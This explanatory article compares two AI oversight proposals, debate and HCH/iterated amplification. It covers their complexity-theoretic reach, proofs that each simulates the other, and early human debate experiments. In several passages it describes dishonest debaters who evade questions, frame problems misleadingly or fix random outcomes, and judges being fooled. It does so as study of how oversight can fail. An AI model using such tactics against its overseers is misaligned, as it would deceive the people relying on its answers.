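# Debate's verdict and HCH's answer: do the two idealized targets coincide?

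## The two targets: a tree of assisted humans and a judge's verdict after optimal argument

Debate and amplification are two proposals for training AI systems to answer questions that people can neither answer nor check on their own. Most ways of training an AI system to do what people want rely on human judgment. A model can imitate a person who can do the task, or learn from the scores of a person who can't do it but recognizes a good result. Neither method works when the result is too complicated for the person to assess, such as a long proof in unfamiliar mathematics or a plan with a flaw that would take months to find. For these cases, amplification gives the person assistants, which are copies of a model that imitates the person. Debate has two models argue against each other while the person judges.

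Each proposal has an ideal answer, the one that training would produce if the learning went perfectly. Amplification's ideal is the conclusion of HCH, a human who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Debate's ideal is the answer that wins before a judge when both debaters argue as well as possible. Nobody can compute either ideal for a realistic question, but they matter because training approximates them, and better learning won't fix a mistake in the ideal itself. Researchers argued in 2018 that the two ideals nearly coincide, but later work has made that much less clear. If they do coincide, the choice between the schemes depends on cost and ease of training. Otherwise, someone has to work out which ideal is closer to the truth, and on which questions.

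### HCH and iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, described HCH in January 2016. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans consulting HCH*, a version of his text on the technical explanation site Arbital, defines it in two steps. First, a human has a machine that answers each question exactly as that human would. Second, the human whom the machine imitates also has such a machine, which imitates a human with a machine, and so on.

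Suppose the question is whether a town should replace its bridge, and the human has an hour to answer. She might ask what condition the old bridge is in, what a new one would cost and how traffic is likely to change. Each question goes to a copy of her who sees only that question, also has an hour and can ask further copies questions. The copy working on the bridge's condition might ask one copy to read an inspection report and another to find out how fast a certain steel corrodes. Each copy returns her answer to whoever asked, and the human at the top combines the few answers she receives. If everyone above the bottom level asks ten questions and there are six levels below the top, the tree contains 1,111,111 people. Together they put in more than 500 working years, though nobody works for longer than an hour or sees more than a small part of the whole.

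Christiano offered HCH as a model of "a human's enlightened judgment", meaning roughly what a person would conclude with far more time and help than anyone actually gets. The usual descriptions of that idea are vague. For example, it is hard to say what someone would think after 10,000 years of reflection, because we don't know how that time would change them. HCH only requires a fact about what a particular person would say in an ordinary situation, at a desk with a question and a machine, and applies it recursively. This precision was its main selling point. Christiano called HCH the best precisely specified model he had, but he also called it "pretty problematic" and noted that it had few competitors.

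He also hoped that a big tree of people, each thinking briefly, would do about as well as one person thinking for a very long time, but the definition does not guarantee this. Some problems may not split into hour-long pieces. The tree also may not preserve the person's values. A person who reflects for a long time presumably keeps caring about roughly the same things, but we cannot presume the same of a million fragments of reasoning passed between copies.

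"HCH" names a family of trees, and results about one member often fail for another. Four choices matter most:

- Which human. This covers the person's knowledge and care, and also any instructions they follow. A person with a good manual for splitting up questions is, for these purposes, a different human from the same person without one. Christiano's own hopes assume someone "suitably prudent and wise".
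- How much time each copy has. With a minute, a copy can do little more than look something up. With a month, a copy could do a fair amount of research before asking anyone anything.
- What the messages may contain. In weak HCH, messages are ordinary text of bounded length, so anything a copy wants to pass on has to fit in the message. In strong HCH, a message may also contain pointers to stored text of any size. A copy can then hand over a whole library by reference without having read it, which makes strong HCH far more powerful in theory.
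- How deep the tree goes. The 2016 definition sets no floor. That creates a gap, because a human who passes every question on unchanged starts a chain that never reaches anyone who answers, and then the definition does not fix an answer at all. One remedy is a depth limit, with the people at the bottom working unaided. Another is to assume a human whose subquestions always get easier.

Nobody can consult a million copies of one person, so Christiano also defined versions of HCH that a machine could run. For a prediction algorithm P, he defined HCH<sup>P</sup> as P's prediction of what the human would say after consulting HCH<sup>P</sup>. Here P stands in for the human at every level, and its errors at one level feed into the next. A system that gave P's best guess about the output of true HCH would generally be more accurate, but it is harder to build. In another version, max-HCH, a reinforcement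 learner looks for the output that a human would rate highest after consulting max-HCH. The human there grades answers instead of writing them, which looks a little like judging a debate. Christiano hoped that such systems would be as capable as the algorithm inside them and would still reflect the human's enlightened judgment. He was unsure of both, and he saw a tension between them, since a more guarded human makes the system safer but less capable.

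Iterated amplification is the training scheme that aims at HCH. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) summarize the basic step in *AI safety via debate*. A human breaks a question that is too hard to answer directly into subquestions, the current model answers those, and the human uses its answers to assemble an answer to the original question. The model then trains on the question and the assembled answer. The first model, M<sub>0</sub>, imitates the human working alone. M<sub>1</sub> learns to imitate the human with M<sub>0</sub> as an assistant, M<sub>2</sub> learns to imitate the human with M<sub>1</sub>, and so on. If every imitation is perfect, M<sub>n</sub> gives exactly the answers of an HCH tree with n levels below the top, and if the sequence converges, its limit is HCH without a depth limit. Real imitation is imperfect, so a trained model can depart from HCH for reasons unrelated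 to HCH itself.

### The debate game and its verdict

The 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, introduced debate as a game for two AI agents and a human judge. The simplest version has five parts:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
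4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as to reward the agent who said the most useful true thing. The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs do. After training, nobody has to hold the debate, because the answer an agent gives in the second step is the output wanted from the system.

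Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent resigns because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The agents never list everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. Each reply attacks the point just made, so the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. An agent who changes course partway, for example by switching to Hawaii, loses. One path can represent the whole tree only because both agents know the rest of the tree and would have chosen a different path if it had helped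 them more.

Optimal play makes this exact. Take a yes-or-no question q, with Alice arguing for yes and Bob for no. Call Alice's statements x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on, and Bob's y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and so on. Let J be the judge, treated as a fixed rule that returns 1 if the finished debate convinces them of yes and 0 otherwise. The value of the game is

$$V_J(q) = \max_{x_1} \min_{y_1} \cdots \max_{x_n} \min_{y_n} J(q, x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_n, y_n).$$

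We evaluate the formula from the inside out. Bob, who speaks last, picks a statement that makes the judge say no, if one exists. Alice, who speaks just before him, knows this and looks for a statement that leaves him no such reply. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the opening. The resulting value is debate's verdict on q for the judge J, and it is 1 exactly when Alice has an opening that she can defend against every possible reply.

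For an open question such as the vacation one, the verdict is an answer that an optimal debater can give without losing to a rival answer. More than one answer may qualify if the judge considers two destinations equally good. If the judge can be persuaded to prefer Alaska to Bali, Bali to Hawaii and Hawaii to Alaska, whoever answers second can always win, so there may be no verdict.

The subscript J matters because the formula contains no term for truth. A judge with different beliefs or instructions defines a different game, possibly with a different verdict. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the further claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold for some judges and questions and fail for others. Where it holds, they expect optimal debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

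"AI safety via debate" reports one machine experiment, which shows roughly how far the verdict can be from the truth because the game is small enough for software to play close to optimally. Two debaters see a handwritten digit that the judge, a small image classifier, does not see. One debater has to name the right digit and the other a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels from the pen stroke, six in all, and the judge decides which named digit fits better. Both debaters choose each pixel by searching through 10,000 simulated continuations, with full access to the judge. From six random pixels, the judge identifies 59.4% of digits. With debate, the honest side wins 88.9% of the time, even though the liar is credited with a win if any of the nine wrong digits would have succeeded.

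So adversarial play helped this judge a great deal, but the judge still sided with a liar on about one image in nine. The successful lies cluster on a few digits. A debater can easily pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only inked pixels, and the best evidence against an 8 is blank space where an 8 would have ink. The verdict here depends on what the rules let a debater show as well as on the judge.

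### Complexity classes

To compare the two schemes without arguing about human psychology, researchers replace the human with an algorithm and ask which problems each scheme can then solve. Because the algorithm stands for a person with limited time, it must run in polynomial time, meaning that on a question of length n, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>. An algorithm that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps is too slow, since at n = 100 it already needs about 10<sup>30</sup>. The AI agents are assumed to have unlimited computing power. No real system does, so Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only".

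Five classes of problems come up again and again.

| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time | Are these particular users of a social network all friends with one another? |
| NP | Problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Does the network contain any group of k users who are all friends? |
| PSPACE | Problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in Go on an n-by-n board, with a limit on the number of turns? |
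| EXP | Problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time | Can White force a win in chess on an n-by-n board, with no limit on the number of moves? |
| NEXP | Problems whose exponentially long solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time | A short program describes a map with 2<sup>n</sup> countries. Are three colors enough to keep neighbors different? |

The friendship example comes from the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Checking a named group of 300 users is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every group. The Go example shows why a limit on memory is less restrictive than a limit on time. A program can explore every line of play one after another, erasing each before starting the next, so it only has to store one line at a time. Without a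 turn limit, a game can last exponentially long, and the natural method for the chess problem uses an exponentially large table of all positions.

Each class contains the one before it:

$$\mathrm{P} \subseteq \mathrm{NP} \subseteq \mathrm{PSPACE} \subseteq \mathrm{EXP} \subseteq \mathrm{NEXP}.$$

An algorithm that can solve a problem can ignore any solution offered to it, which gives the first and last links. Polynomial memory is enough to try all short solutions in turn, so PSPACE contains NP. A program with m bits of memory has only about 2<sup>m</sup> possible states, and it loops forever if it repeats one. So if it stops, it stops within exponential time, and EXP contains PSPACE.

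Much less is known about which links are strict, meaning that the larger class contains problems the smaller one does not. The time hierarchy theorem of 1965 shows that enough extra time always lets algorithms solve new problems, so P is strictly smaller than EXP. A version for checking solutions, from the 1970s, puts NP strictly below NEXP. At least one of the three links from P to EXP must therefore be strict, as must at least one of the three from NP to NEXP, but nobody has proved that any particular link is. Known results still allow P to equal PSPACE, or PSPACE to equal NEXP, though not both. Most theorists expect every link to be strict, and papers sometimes present this as settled. Irving and colleagues, for instance, write the inclusion between PSPACE and the counting class #P as strict, which is also unproved.

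This needs a date, because AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the fall of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard NP problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. An algorithm can beat exponential time and still be slower than any polynomial, so the refutation leaves P versus NP open. On November 23 both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for computations that only add and multiply. The result means that the permanent is far harder to compute than the determinant, a related function. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such computations could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. The same week, Yupan Liu proved that a two-message form of quantum interactive proof has exactly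 the power of PSPACE. This gives another description of PSPACE but doesn't change what is known about how the five classes relate.

P versus NP was still open on December 3, when Fortnow wrote that the field has no good approach to it and that he does not expect a proof in his lifetime. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, was 96% confident that P ≠ NP, up one point after the VP result. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he now felt a proof "is not far". Fortnow and Aaronson disagree about how soon a proof will come, and neither reports a new separation in the chain.

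Even a proof of P ≠ NP would help only a little in comparing debate and HCH. It would show that P is smaller than PSPACE, the class that basic debate reaches, but not whether PSPACE is smaller than EXP or NEXP. The theoretical differences between versions of debate and HCH mostly depend on that second question. A scheme that reaches NEXP is more powerful than one that reaches PSPACE only if the two classes differ, which is reasonable to believe but unproven.

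### Three meanings of "coincide"

The claim that debate's verdict and HCH's answer coincide can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

In the most demanding sense, the two targets coincide only if both schemes give the same answer to every question when the same person sits at every node of the HCH tree and judges the debate. In HCH, that person thinks of subquestions and combines the replies. In debate, they weigh arguments that somebody else has chosen. The definitions don't require someone who is good at the first job to be good at the second. For example, if a traveler never thinks about passports, neither will any copy of her in the HCH tree, so the tree may well recommend Bali without considering whether she has one. In a debate, one of the debaters, Alice, would bring up the passport because it wins her the game.

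Two schemes have the same reach if they can solve the same class of problems, each with a human procedure chosen to suit the problem. Results about complexity classes are of this kind: to show that debate or HCH reaches a class, a theorist takes a problem in the class and designs a judge, or a rule for asking and combining subquestions, that makes the scheme solve it. The theorist may use unrelated procedures for HCH and debate, and new ones for the next problem. Two schemes can therefore have the same reach without giving the same answers, which would require them to agree whatever person fills the human role in both.

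The schemes could also rest on the same assumptions about human judgment. Debate gives true answers if refuting a lie before the judge is easier than telling one. HCH gives true answers if people can split hard questions into parts they can handle and put the parts back together without adding errors. If these conditions were equivalent, anyone good enough for one scheme would be good enough for the other, and with such a person both schemes would give the true answer. Schemes that agreed in the demanding sense, for every person and every question, would also share their assumptions, since each would be right exactly when the other was. But shared assumptions would not guarantee that agreement, because with a person who falls short, the schemes could go wrong in different ways.

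## 2018: why debate and amplification were thought approximately equivalent

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and their 2018 paper argues that the two are approximately equivalent. Its theoretical argument is that both schemes reach the complexity class PSPACE, and its practical argument is that the models each scheme trains play similar roles. The paper covers this in about two pages and leaves several short steps to the reader.

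### Debate with a limited judge reaches exactly PSPACE

How much a debate can settle depends on how many statements it allows. In the social network example, the judge can check whether the users on a list are all friends with each other. With no statements, the judge works alone and can only solve problems in P. With one statement, Alice can show the judge a group of 300 friends, and debate can solve problems in NP. With two, the judge can find out whether the largest group has exactly 300 members. Alice names a group of 300, Bob tries to name one of 301, and if he can't, the answer is yes. Each further statement moves debate one level up a series of complexity classes called the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve problems in PSPACE.

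A yes-or-no problem is in PSPACE if and only if there is a polynomial-time judge J such that, in polynomial-length debates, the value V<sub>J</sub>(q) is correct for every question q. Irving and colleagues prove that every PSPACE problem has such a judge by citing a textbook theorem. Bun (2023) gives the arguments for both directions in *Lecture Notes 7*, for a course on complexity theory.

The easier direction is that debate never goes beyond PSPACE. Suppose the whole transcript has N bits. A program can find the winner from any unfinished transcript as follows:

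1. Add a 0 to the transcript, work out who wins from there, and note the result.
2. Erase everything else, add a 1 instead, and work out who wins from there in the same memory.
3. If the bit was Alice's to choose, she wins if either result favors her. If it was Bob's, she wins only if both do.

The program runs the judge when the transcript is complete. At any moment it stores one transcript, at most one recorded result for each bit, and whatever the judge needs in memory, which together take polynomial space. The program takes about 2<sup>N</sup> steps, but PSPACE doesn't limit time.

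For the other direction, take any algorithm that uses polynomial memory. A snapshot of it, with everything in its memory and its current position, fits in m bits for some polynomial m. There are at most 2<sup>m</sup> snapshots, so if the algorithm ever says yes, it does so within 2<sup>m</sup> steps. Alice claims that it gets from the starting snapshot to a "yes" snapshot in that many steps. Write R<sub>i</sub>(u, v) for the claim that it gets from snapshot u to snapshot v in at most 2<sup>i</sup> steps. Then

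$$R_i(u,v) \iff \exists z\,\big(R_{i-1}(u,z) \wedge R_{i-1}(z,v)\big).$$

In words, a long run exists exactly when it has a midpoint z with both halves valid. So Alice names a midpoint, Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice names the midpoint of that half, and so on. After m rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks whether the algorithm would take it.

If Alice's claim is true, she names the real midpoint each time, and whichever half Bob picks is true. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, and Bob picks a false one. She ends up defending a step that the algorithm doesn't take. With snapshots of 100 bits, the algorithm could run for about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, but the debate has only 100 rounds, in which Alice writes 10,000 bits and Bob writes 100.

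The debate stays short because Bob picks only one half of the formula at each level, so the judge follows a single path. Writing out both halves would double the length at every level and make the result exponentially long. Alice can't know in advance which path Bob will choose.

The judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) add a last stage in which Alice carries out the judge's own procedure. They treat the procedure as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits. Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob points to a value that doesn't follow from its gate's inputs. The judge reads only Bob's pointer and three of Alice's bits, which comes to 23 bits for a procedure with a million gates. They prove that a judge who reads a number of bits logarithmic in the length of the question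 can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which are those an algorithm can solve using polynomial memory and a polynomial-length hint for each question length. This is encouraging about how much human time debate needs, though the result measures bits rather than time and assumes that the judge never misreads a bit.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues work through the example of counting the primes below 2<sup>n</sup>. The judge can quickly test whether any one number is prime, but there are 2<sup>n</sup> numbers, and the fastest counting method the paper cites still takes roughly 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps. The problem is in PSPACE because a program can check the numbers one by one, storing only the running count.

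In the debate, Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. The judge checks that the two halves add up, Bob says which half is wrong, and Alice splits that half in the same way. Take n = 4. There are six primes below 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. If Alice says seven, the debate might go like this:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
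| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 below 8, 3 from 8 up | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 below 12, 2 from 12 up | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 below 14, 1 from 14 up | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts have to add up at every stage, so one part of each split must include it, and Bob picks that part. If she says six and splits the count honestly, Bob has no false count to challenge. For n = 100, the debate takes 100 rounds and the judge tests one number, although the range contains about 10<sup>30</sup> numbers.

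At the end of this debate, the judge knows that 15 isn't prime and has checked a few sums, but she has not verified that there are four primes below 8. If she voted for the total she now found more believable, it isn't obvious that Alice should lose, since a mistake about 15 is little evidence about the rest of the range. The theorem needs a judge who follows a rule: claims that Bob leaves alone count as true, and Alice loses the whole debate if the last claim fails. That rule makes sense only if Bob would have attacked any false claim. Demski (2020), in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, called this strange behavior to expect from a human judge. Demski preferred to imagine a judge who weighs each claim on its merits, and thought that such a judge would naturally get debate only to NP. The objection leaves the theorem intact, but the theorem is about who wins under the judge's rule, which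 can differ from what the judge finds convincing.

### Two definitions of PSPACE and three modules

HCH can count primes with the same breakdown. The person at the top asks one copy of herself to count the primes in the lower half of the range and another to count those in the upper half, then adds the two replies. Each copy does the same with her own half. At the bottom, a copy given a single number tests whether that number is prime. The tree has n levels below the top, one for each round of the debate. HCH visits every branch, while the debate visits only the branch that Bob disputes.

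More generally, PSPACE has two equivalent definitions. One uses adversarial games of polynomial length, as debate does, and the other uses recursion of polynomial depth, in which a procedure calls itself on smaller problems and combines the results. Irving and colleagues match the second definition to amplification and conclude that the two schemes should have similar capabilities, "at least in theory".

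HCH of polynomial depth stays within PSPACE if each person in the tree is a polynomial-time algorithm and messages are ordinary text. A program can play the people one at a time, keeping notes only for the current person and those above them in the tree. This takes polynomial memory even when the tree is exponentially large. HCH of polynomial depth also reaches all of PSPACE, because it can compute the result of any debate, as shown below. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) gives another proof that HCH reaches PSPACE, but it uses a chain of copies that can be exponentially long. The 2018 comparison assumes polynomial depth, and dropping that limit changes the result.

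The practical half of the argument compares the models that each scheme trains. Irving and colleagues divide amplification into three modules, all of which learn by supervised learning:

| Module | Job | What it learns from | Closest part of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerer | Gives an answer to a question | Answers assembled from subanswers | One debater |
| Questioner | Breaks the question into subquestions | Subquestions that humans wrote | The other debater |
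| Checker | Combines the subanswers into an answer | Answers that humans gave after seeing subanswers | The judge |

The Questioner fits this comparison least well. A debater wins by finding the weakest point in the opponent's case, whereas the Questioner asks what a human would have asked and isn't rewarded for exposing the Answerer's mistakes. Irving and colleagues therefore describe debate as two powerful agents explaining things to a human, or to a model of one, and amplification as one powerful agent learning with the help of two models of humans. They suggest bringing the schemes closer by training the Questioner to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers, or by training debaters partly on statements that humans wrote.

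The mapping also relates the two schemes' assumptions. Debate needs lying to be harder than refuting a lie, while ordinary amplification, in which a human both asks the questions and judges the replies, needs lying to be harder than questioning a lie. Amplification's assumption is stronger in one respect, because the human has to think of the question that exposes the lie. Irving and colleagues say that training the Questioner adversarially would remove this requirement.

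In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) built a working version of amplification, with the Questioner and Checker merged into one model. They tested it on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The system learned the tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up questions, while the other model needed tens of millions of solved questions. The experiment shows that this kind of training can be stable. However, a hand-written algorithm played the human, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can break up real questions. It also didn't compare amplification with debate.

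### How debate finds the answer of a fixed HCH tree

In some conditions there is a much tighter link than equal reach, with debate giving the very answer that HCH gives, mistakes and all.

Fix a finite HCH tree, including every subquestion in it. Also fix what the human would answer at each node, for any subanswers she might receive. Write h<sub>v</sub> for that rule at node v, and v<sub>1</sub>, ..., v<sub>k</sub> for the nodes that answer her subquestions. HCH computes the answer A(v) from the bottom up:

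$$A(v) = h_v\big(A(v_1), \ldots, A(v_k)\big).$$

At the bottom there are no subanswers, and A(v) is what the human says unaided.

Alice and Bob can debate the same tree. Alice states an answer to the top question and to each of its subquestions. The judge checks whether the human at the top, given those subanswers, would have reached Alice's answer, and Alice loses if not. Otherwise, Bob either concedes or challenges one subanswer, which Alice must defend in the same way, by answering its subquestions. They continue until Bob concedes or they reach the bottom of the tree, where the judge compares Alice's claim with what the human would say unaided.

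Alice can survive every possible challenge if and only if her answer is the one HCH computes. The proof is by induction from the bottom nodes up. At a bottom node v, the judge accepts only A(v). For a higher node v, suppose the result already holds for the nodes below it.

- If Alice claims A(v), she lists the answers that HCH computes for the subquestions. They lead the human to A(v), and Alice can defend each of them.
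- If she claims anything else, those answers can't be her subanswers, because they would lead the human to A(v). So either her subanswers fail to support her claim and the judge rejects it at once, or at least one of them differs from HCH's answer. Bob challenges that one, and she can't defend it.

The same argument works when later subquestions depend on earlier replies, as long as Alice lists the subquestions in order and the judge checks that the human would have asked them.

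Although Irving and colleagues model their judges as limited but free of error, the link between the two answers holds for any human whose verdicts are the same in both schemes, even if some of those verdicts are wrong. Suppose that, in the tree about the town bridge, the copy who reads the inspection report misreads it and says the steel is sound when it is cracked. Her mistake carries up the tree, and HCH advises the town to keep the bridge. In the debate, Alice might truthfully answer that the steel is cracked and the town should replace the bridge. Bob leads her down to the inspection report, the judge misreads it in the same way, and Alice loses.

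Debate takes far less human work than HCH. For the bridge question, HCH needs all 1,111,111 people in the tree, while the debate follows one path of at most seven nodes, which takes at most seven hours of human work. Alice gives at most 61 answers, one to the main question and ten at each of the six levels below it, and Bob makes at most six choices.

The saving depends on Bob's choice of path. Suppose that 999,999 of the million people at the bottom would agree with Alice, and that her case rests on one false claim about the remaining person. If Bob chose branches at random, he would reach that person once in a million debates, but an optimal Bob does so every time. In the online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, one participant called this the main advantage of debate. An error deep in an amplification tree may never come up in training, but a debater with a reason to find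 it can steer toward it. The participant had argued for debates on the same grounds in 2015.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits made of AND and OR gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the debater who claims that the output is 0 points to an input that is 0. At an OR gate, the debater who claims that the output is 1 points to an input that is 1. The debaters continue gate by gate until they reach a single bit of the question, which the judge looks up. The debater whose claim is true can always point to an input with the claimed value when it is their turn to choose, so the final bit reveals the circuit's output.

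With real people, the fixed verdicts are the hardest condition to meet. A copy in HCH sees only one question and its subanswers. A judge who has followed the debate also knows what the debaters said earlier and what is at stake, and so might decide differently. Using seven judges who each see one node would come closer to meeting the condition. The people in both schemes also have to interpret each question the same way, which fails if Alice can make statements so ambiguous that the judge can't establish what they mean. Finally, the tree has to be the one HCH would use, but debaters left to themselves may choose a different decomposition.

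### How HCH computes the value of a debate

The simulation in the other direction works for any judge and any debate of limited length. Give the person in HCH a question q, a debate transcript that may be unfinished, and these instructions:

- If the transcript is complete, judge it.
- If Alice moves next, ask one copy who wins when the next bit is 0, and another who wins when it is 1. Answer "Alice" if either copy does.
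- If Bob moves next, ask the same two subquestions. Answer "Bob" if either copy does.

The person at the top starts with an empty transcript. Her answer is V<sub>J</sub>(q), because the instructions compute the alternating maxima and minima of debate's value one bit at a time. The program that searches the game tree does the same calculation, but here a different copy of the person handles each position. The tree is as deep as the transcript is long, so HCH needs only polynomial depth for a debate of polynomial length. Debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, so HCH of polynomial depth can too.

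Running this would be impractical, because a debate of 1,000 bits, roughly one long sentence, already needs 2<sup>1000</sup> people at the bottom. It is still exact as a statement about ideals, and it means that HCH also has the judge's weaknesses. If some string of text would trick the judge into favoring Alice whatever Bob replied, one of the copies will see that string, be tricked in the same way, and report a win for Alice.

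The two simulations use different trees. In the first, the nodes are questions and the branches are subquestions. In the second, the nodes are unfinished debates and the branches are possible next bits. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, made a similar distinction in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Barnes described debate as another way of using the kind of tree found in HCH, but said the tree of everything debaters could say is related to, and slightly different from, the tree of claims that support an answer.

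Each simulation also requires the human to follow particular instructions. In the first, the judge enforces the breakdown from a given HCH tree. In the second, the people in HCH search through possible debates, which is probably not how anyone would start if asked whether to replace a bridge. So the simulations show that either scheme can imitate the other given the right instructions, but not that a person who approached each scheme in her own way would get the same answer from both.

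### The differences that Irving and colleagues conceded

Irving and colleagues wrote that the equivalence is "far from exact". In debate, feedback concerns the whole game: the judge picks a winner, and the learning algorithm has to work out which statements helped. In amplification, the model has an assembled answer to learn from for each question. Debate as they present it also uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards, while the simplest forms of amplification use supervised learning. They thought all of these differences could be changed. For example, amplification can use reinforcement learning if the model proposes two answers and a human, helped by subquestions, picks the better one, which looks a lot like a debate. Irving added in the online discussion that amplification seems less adversarial because it can use supervised learning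 alone, but that neither he nor Christiano was happy to rely heavily on that.

For Christiano and colleagues, the main conceptual difference is that amplification has an independent copy with no stake in the main question answer each subquestion, while in debate the subanswers come from a debater defending a particular conclusion. This doesn't change the outcome on the fixed tree, because any subanswer that differs from HCH's loses to a challenge.

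The difference between debate and HCH can matter when chance is involved. Suppose the question is how a random process will turn out after many steps, and the desired answer is a typical outcome. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest Alice could choose the noise herself, so that every step is plausible but the overall result is extremely unlikely. If she claims that 100 coin tosses all came up heads, Bob can keep halving the sequence, but he will end up with a single toss that came up heads, which is unremarkable. In this simple case he could point to the total, but Irving and colleagues doubt that dishonesty can always be exposed this way. An HCH tree whose members tossed their own coins would not have this problem, because nobody in it gains from a particular result. The PSPACE theorem still holds for debate if the random numbers are fixed in advance as part of the question,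 but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical agents could learn to play the resulting game.

They also conceded that debate has an advantage when both schemes are shallow. In the vacation question, there are N possible destinations, and a human can reliably say which of any two is better. Debate needs two moves, however large N is. Alice names a destination, and Bob names a rival. If Alice's choice isn't the best, Bob can name a better one and win, so her only safe choice is the best of all N.

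In amplification, a human has to set up comparisons to find the winner. If each person compares two options, the tree is a knockout tournament whose depth is the base-2 logarithm of N, so 1,024 destinations take ten rounds and 1,023 comparisons. If each person compares ten options, the tree is shallower, but its depth still grows with the logarithm of N. In debate, Bob can go straight to the one rival that matters, while a person in HCH who doesn't know which rival that is needs all of them compared. In the online discussion, Irving described this difference as debate's ability to handle trees with very many branches at each node.

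The advantage depends on the question. If the question is which destination is best, an opponent who knows of a better one can refute a wrong answer by naming it. But an average or total depends on every item. Irving and colleagues note that even a simple average over a large dataset requires a debate of logarithmic depth, because the debaters have to keep splitting the set until they reach one item. In the prime-counting problem, debate needs n rounds and HCH needs n levels, so their depths are equal.

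Irving and colleagues say that amplification can match debate on the vacation question if developers train the Questioner adversarially. When the Answerer says Alaska, such a Questioner would skip the tournament and ask whether Bali is better, if it had found that Bali is the answer's weak point. Two steps would then be enough for any number of destinations. But the Questioner would be doing Bob's job of finding the weak point, and the human would no longer choose the subquestions.

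## 2019 to 2020: cross-examination raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP

The PSPACE proof requires Bob to steer the debate to a false step in Alice's argument and the judge to see that the step is false. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried this with people in all three roles. It often failed, so the team added a rule called cross-examination. The rule also changed which problems debate can solve in theory.

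### The physics debates

If someone who knows no physics pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has little reason to get them right. A model trained on that person's ratings would be in the same position. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, looked for rules under which an expert does best by answering correctly, with human experts standing in for AI debaters. In each debate, one expert honestly defended the correct answer and another defended a clearly worse one. A judge without their expertise had to decide which answer was correct. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

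The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team wanted questions that the debaters understood thoroughly and that smart, attentive judges often got wrong. It avoided questions that a single decisive argument could settle, and formal mathematics, where it was already fairly confident that debate works.

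In the early debates, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters about anything they liked. Crowd workers, who tended to rush, judged the first transcripts. The team then found capable, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and who spent about an hour on a debate, but the results were still unreliable. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or reply with another question. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest side asked what "varying" meant and demanded an explanation of something else. Judges had trouble keeping track of which objections still needed an answer. Dishonest debaters also did well when they chose the framework, because they could break the problem down misleadingly and then make only true claims.

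The team then tried a recursive format, which is closer to the game in the PSPACE proof. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then object to parts of each other's argument. The next round covers one disputed objection, and whoever wins the last and narrowest round wins the debate. This makes it harder to change the subject, but the outcome now depends on the exact meaning of a short statement, and 250 characters are often too few to define an unfamiliar concept precisely.

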